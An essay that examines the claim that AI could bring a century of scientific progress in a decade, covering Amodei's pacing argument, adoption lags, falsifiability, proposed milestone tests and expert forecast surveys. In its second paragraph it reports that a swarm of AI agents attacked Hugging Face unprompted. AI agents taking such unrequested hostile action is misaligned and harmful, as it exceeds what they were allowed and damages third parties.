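By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. He begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In 2024, he had counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI. Counting from 2026 leaves less time for the same work, unless powerful AI has already arrived.

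Amodei then argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He says he changed his view because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. More time would also let the public debate how society should use AI. This alarmed argument about slow human decisions comes a few paragraphs after the hopeful argument about medicine.

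The hopeful argument is that delay means some people die before a cure arrives. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Starting the accelerated decade a year late would set each discovery back by one year, not ten, but people who died during that year would never benefit. Anyone deciding whether to accept the delay has to compare those deaths with the reduction in risk, and the phrase "a century in a decade" does not help estimate either.

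In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he had entered the field to speed up medical research but soon realised that AI could bring both "great good *and* great ill". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays this way. He also complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This criticism applies less to Amodei's 2024 essay, which argued at length that AI could transform medicine. But that essay described what would happen if everything went right, so it can't show that everything will go right.

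### Does the phrase mislead?

"A century in a decade" can easily suggest that the future will repeat the last century, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse carefully separate their replay of the last century from their forecast, but nobody knows what people would discover in the next century, so all the vivid details come from the past. Their picture of the past is not especially flattering, since it includes biological weapons and the spread of fascism along with penicillin. It misleads mainly because readers already know how it ends, including that the Cuban missile crisis didn't lead to nuclear war. People living through an accelerated decade wouldn't know how their own crises would end.

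The replay also speeds up every field tenfold. But MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the real speed-up "won't be uniform", and Amodei's 2024 forecast didn't cover all of science, so it is unfair to say they promised an even acceleration. Still, readers may remember the replay better than the caveat. If mathematics sped up far more than engineering, people might have had the mathematics of 2025 before the rockets of 1969, and the decade would not have looked like a faster version of history.

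Shorter versions of the argument are more misleading. Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, also summarised it in its newsletter. The summary leaves out the warning that progress would be uneven. It says that a compressed century is "in fact what we should expect to see", while the paper's abstract says only that AI "could" drive such progress. The summary adds that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". It also claims that current trends in AI would effectively have to stop for business as usual to continue. It doesn't mention the paper's concession that the case is unclear if researchers run out of work that can be done in parallel, as in Trammell's model.

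A more serious problem is that the phrase makes discoveries seem to take effect at once. In the replay, MacAskill and Moorhouse speed up the social changes that followed new technology, and only later say that society would probably lag behind. Amodei notes in a footnote that many of AI's effects on society may come a few years after the technology is ready.

ITIF and Amodei both use mobile phones as evidence about how quickly technology spreads, but reach opposite conclusions. ITIF counts from the first call in 1973 and finds that phones took ten years to go on sale and 43 to overtake landlines in American homes. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. Both can be right, because phones were already a mature product by then. A new invention in an accelerated decade would probably be more like the phone of 1973, at least at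 first.

Slow adoption weakens the hopeful argument more than the alarmed one, because a new drug helps few people until it is widely available, while a single group could do enormous harm by building and using a new biological weapon. The difference is smaller for weapons that need large factories, as the first atomic bombs did. Making a biological weapon also takes practical skill, and in the laboratory trial of mid-2025, AI gave untrained people little measurable help with the full sequence of tasks. Still, dangers that need only a few users are likely to arrive before benefits that need millions.

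The phrase can also be used as a slogan, with a large number in place of an argument. The two main texts do give arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse give equations and state their assumptions, and Amodei explains why he expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. Readers can dispute those reasons, though it is hard to say what result would prove the forecast wrong.

Both arguments could also hold if progress were slower than a century in a decade. If the decade brought only 38 years of progress, as in Trammell's model with fishing out and the conservative scenario, a four-year presidential term would still contain about 15 years' worth. Governments could struggle to keep up, and patients could get treatments decades sooner than they otherwise would.

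## Whether the claim can be proved wrong

Suppose that by 2045 AI systems do most of the world's research thinking, yet technology is advancing only slightly faster than now. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that AI hasn't really reached parity, that the effects need a few more years to appear, that progress in mathematics has made up for slow progress elsewhere, or that governments held AI back. Their paper allows all four replies. A critic could therefore call the claim unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation would show it to be false.

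The charge that the claim can't be proved wrong has a basis in the text. MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity by what a doubling of the world's human researchers would contribute. Nobody can test this by doubling the number of researchers, and there is no agreed alternative test. They allow for lags of "a few years" but set no maximum. They use "technological progress" in a "very broad sense" without saying how much each kind of advance counts. They expect a century in a decade only if the world keeps scaling up AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down". A worldwide treaty would clearly be such an agreement, but it is less clear whether a few companies pausing for several months would be.

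### Untestable, or not testable yet

A claim about what will happen after parity can be falsifiable even though parity hasn't arrived. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse under 50 lorries has made a clear prediction, even if nobody has driven that many across it.

The version of the claim based on total factor productivity (TFP) is nearly specific enough to be proved wrong. It requires TFP to grow 3.5-fold in ten years, and lacks only a date for parity and a limit on the lag. If AI reached parity in 2035 and the limit were five years, it would be clear by 2050 whether the claim was right.

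To set a date for parity, each field could appoint a panel of researchers to compare months-long projects by AI with similar projects by people, without knowing which were which. Parity would count as reached once panels in fields that account for most research judged the AI projects at least as good. This wouldn't measure exactly what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by parity, but it would stop anyone from moving the starting date afterwards.

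The exception for a slowdown could also be defined numerically, using the conservative scenario's growth rates for algorithms and computing power. If both trends continued at those rates after parity and technology still didn't speed up, a slowdown couldn't explain the failure. The claim would remain untested if a treaty stopped those trends.

The broad version of the claim cannot be tested as stated, because two people could agree about every discovery made in a decade and still disagree about whether those discoveries amounted to a century of progress. Amodei's baseline is what human biologists would have achieved without AI, which nobody will be able to observe once AI is doing much of the biology. The best substitute is an estimate that experts write down beforehand.

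A clear failure would be evidence against a forecast that is only "more likely than not", but it wouldn't strictly refute it. Suppose a believer gives the accelerated decade a 60 per cent chance after parity, and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. A reader who began evenly split between them should be about 70 per cent confident in the sceptic after a failure (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40)), or 92 per cent confident in the believer after a success. A failure would be weaker evidence than a success because the believer's forecast is less confident than the sceptic's.

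### What people could check before parity

Jones would measure the share of research tasks that AI can take over in each field by comparing how much work AI and people complete per dollar. AI counts as having taken over a task only if it does the task at least as cheaply as a person.

The usual average of test scores would make AI look too useful because it ignores bottlenecks. Suppose AI gets 100 times as much done per dollar as a person on half of its tasks, and the same amount on the other half. The ordinary average is about 50 times, but Jones's formula gives 3.3 times when θ, its measure of bottlenecks, is −1.

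He also suggests estimating θ by experiment. Researchers could give some teams much more help with one task, such as data analysis, and see how much the finished work improved. If a huge improvement in one task barely changed the result, θ would be low and bottlenecks would be strong.

These measurements could count heavily against the claim even before AI reaches parity. Suppose they showed that a quarter of all research tasks are physical steps that neither AI nor robots can speed up. With a θ of −1 and a fixed budget, even perfect AI could then make research at most 16 times as productive (1/0.25²). That is less than the roughly 54-fold increase needed for a century of progress in a decade, after accounting for fishing out. The finding wouldn't be final, because someone might later invent a better robot or a way to avoid the slow steps.

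The overall pace of progress before parity is much less informative. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it will be 4 per cent of human effort a year before parity. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, technology would then be advancing 3 per cent faster than without AI. If effort grows fivefold a year, technology would be advancing 15 per cent faster, which would raise TFP growth from 1.25 to about 1.4 per cent. A change that small would be lost among the normal fluctuations in TFP growth, so ordinary productivity growth today is not evidence that the claim is false.

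A better test is to look at a single field where AI already does much of the work. In April 2026, METR published an analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, that separated contributions by people from those by AI agents. If agents took over most of the work and the records fell no faster, that would be evidence against a large effect from extra AI effort, but only weak evidence, because records also get harder to beat as training times approach a minimum. Faster records wouldn't show that progress in biology was about to speed up either, because a contest with one clear score suits AI unusually well.

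### What people could check after parity

TFP would have to grow by an average of about 13 per cent a year to match a century of growth in a decade, but it wouldn't start at that rate. The table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation, with no lag and no effect from AI before parity. The middle column assumes that research effort grows at a constant rate, just fast enough to produce a century of TFP growth in ten years.

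| Year after parity | TFP growth if the decade just reaches a century | TFP growth in the conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 7% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 19% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 37% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% |

The conservative scenario would be easy to check. If TFP growth were still about 2 per cent in the fourth year after the lag ended, some part of the equation would be badly wrong. Economists would need to wait longer to identify a decade that produced barely a century of progress, because its first two or three years would look like an ordinary boom.

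TFP could also stay low because firms and hospitals were slow to adopt new discoveries. To test the claim about discovery separately, experts could list milestones before parity is reached and estimate when each would happen under ordinary progress.

Part of this has a small precedent. In autumn 2023, the Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting platform Metaculus asked experts to review five proposals in the life sciences. Each proposal had two milestones, and reviewers forecast the chance of reaching each one and its scientific and social impact (Federation of American Scientists, *Predicting Progress Forecasting*, 2024). Their forecasts of impact could help set the weights in a larger basket.

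Choosing the milestones would be difficult. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, looked for milestones that were important, easy to understand and verifiable in the real world, but could not always meet all three criteria. The following examples are meant to balance them.

| Field | Milestone | Who or what would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof that settles whether P equals NP, a central question about the limits of computing | A computer check of a statement agreed in advance |
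| Cell biology | A simulation that predicts the effect of switching off any human gene as reliably as repeating the experiment | Unpublished experiments from several laboratories |
| Medicine | A treatment that delays Alzheimer's disease by five years | A large randomised trial |
| Materials | A superconductor that works at room temperature and normal pressure | Three independent laboratories |
| Energy | A fusion plant that supplies a power grid for a year | The grid operator's records |
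| Physics | Identification of the particles, if any, that make up dark matter | Two experiments that use different methods |

A real basket would need many more milestones, perhaps 40. For each one, experts would estimate the chance of reaching it within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years if AI got no better than it is now. Adding up the chances for each date gives the number of milestones to expect by then. Suppose the totals came to 5, 11, 19 and 28. Reaching 28 milestones in the accelerated decade would then amount to a century of progress by the experts' estimates, while reaching 11 would amount to 25 years.

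The organisers would have to set each field's weight in advance and publish a separate score for each field, so that many new theorems couldn't hide a shortage of new medicines. They would also have to update the basket of milestones until parity, replacing any that researchers had already reached.

The experts' dates are the weakest part of this test. Nobody has a track record at forecasting science a century ahead, and if experts tend to be too pessimistic, ordinary progress will look like acceleration. The basket also leaves out discoveries that nobody has imagined, which could make an extraordinary decade look slower than it was. Scoring the experts' ten-year forecasts before parity would help with the first problem but not the second.

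### What forecasters expect

The closest existing forecast comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that asked AI researchers how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically after machines reached human level. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within 30, the same as in two earlier rounds. A majority also thought there was at least "about an even chance" that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. These answers suggest that AI researchers take the claim seriously but are much less sure that the acceleration would come soon. Only about 300 people answered the two-year and 30-year questions, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone a good judge of how fast laboratories can work.

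METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a more precisely worded pilot study, carried out with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much AI progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and 8 per cent among 10 "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting other events.

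Both groups then made forecasts on the assumption that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The deadline may explain some of this caution, because if AI reached that level in 2027, there would hardly be time for a two-year surge before 2029. But the experts thought the surge more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters were still much more doubtful.

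The study measured progress in AI, not in science generally, and even that was hard to define. It used effective compute as its measure, with a hypothetical panel of experts comparing the economic value of different models. METR found signs that participants had understood the question in different ways. Participants disagreed far more about what would follow from faster AI progress. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year, the median probability was above 18 per cent among experts and below 0.5 per cent among superforecasters. With 18 participants, these figures are useful mainly for showing where participants disagreed.

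The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the panel put the chance at 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter at 30 per cent. Experts disagree so widely about this single milestone that their dates should be used with caution when scoring a basket of milestones.

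The same two groups expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50 per cent and 10 per cent, respectively, of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040. Even 50 per cent wouldn't show that medicine had sped up, because AI could discover half of the new drugs without increasing their number.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert in its LEAP survey gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that panellists had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best. The 23 per cent is therefore not a probability that research will speed up this much. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025),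 the institute corrected its report.

### Amodei's medical predictions

Amodei's list of medical advances is the easiest version of the claim to check, because it names outcomes that doctors already measure. He expects them 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He also imagined a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027. If it did, the advances would be expected between 2032 and 2037, and the table uses those dates.

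| Prediction | What to measure | When a verdict could come |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Share of diseases on an agreed list with an effective vaccine or treatment | 2037 |
| Cancer deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | National rates, adjusted for age | 2037, or a few years later if treatments spread slowly |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | New cases among people who took the treatment | After 2037, unless an early sign of the disease proves reliable |
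| Human lifespan doubled to 150 | Death rates among old people | Partly by 2037, but fully only in the next century |

The cancer prediction is the easiest to check. If death rates keep falling at the recent pace of about 2 per cent a year, they will be 18 per cent lower in ten years. To be 95 per cent lower, they would have to fall by 26 per cent every year. Partial success would also be informative, since halving the death rate in a decade would equal about 34 years of progress at the recent pace.

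The prediction about lifespan is the hardest to check. Someone who started an anti-ageing treatment at 70 in 2037 wouldn't turn 150 until 2117. Falling death rates among people in their eighties and nineties would give encouraging evidence much sooner, but they couldn't show how long those people would live. Amodei thinks research on ageing may depend most on finding reliable biological signs of it, and those signs would also be the only quick way to check this prediction.

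Trial registries would show earlier whether the predictions were likely to fail. At the usual pace, a drug takes about eight years to get from its first human trial to launch, so most treatments that reach patients by 2037 would have to enter trials by 2029. Amodei expects trials to take only about a year from start to finish. If they were still taking eight years in the early 2030s, and few drugs with very large effects had entered them, the predictions would already be unlikely to come true.

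Amodei says the list "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details", and says only that a 95 per cent reduction in cancer "seems possible". One missed target would therefore be weak evidence against his claim. The evidence would be much stronger if, after a decade, cancer deaths had kept falling by 2 per cent a year and most infectious diseases that lack a good vaccine or treatment today still lacked one.

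He could also argue that powerful AI hadn't arrived yet. His definition is more concrete than parity, but "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is still open to dispute. As the head of a leading AI company, he is well placed to remove that doubt by announcing when he thinks the forecast period has begun.
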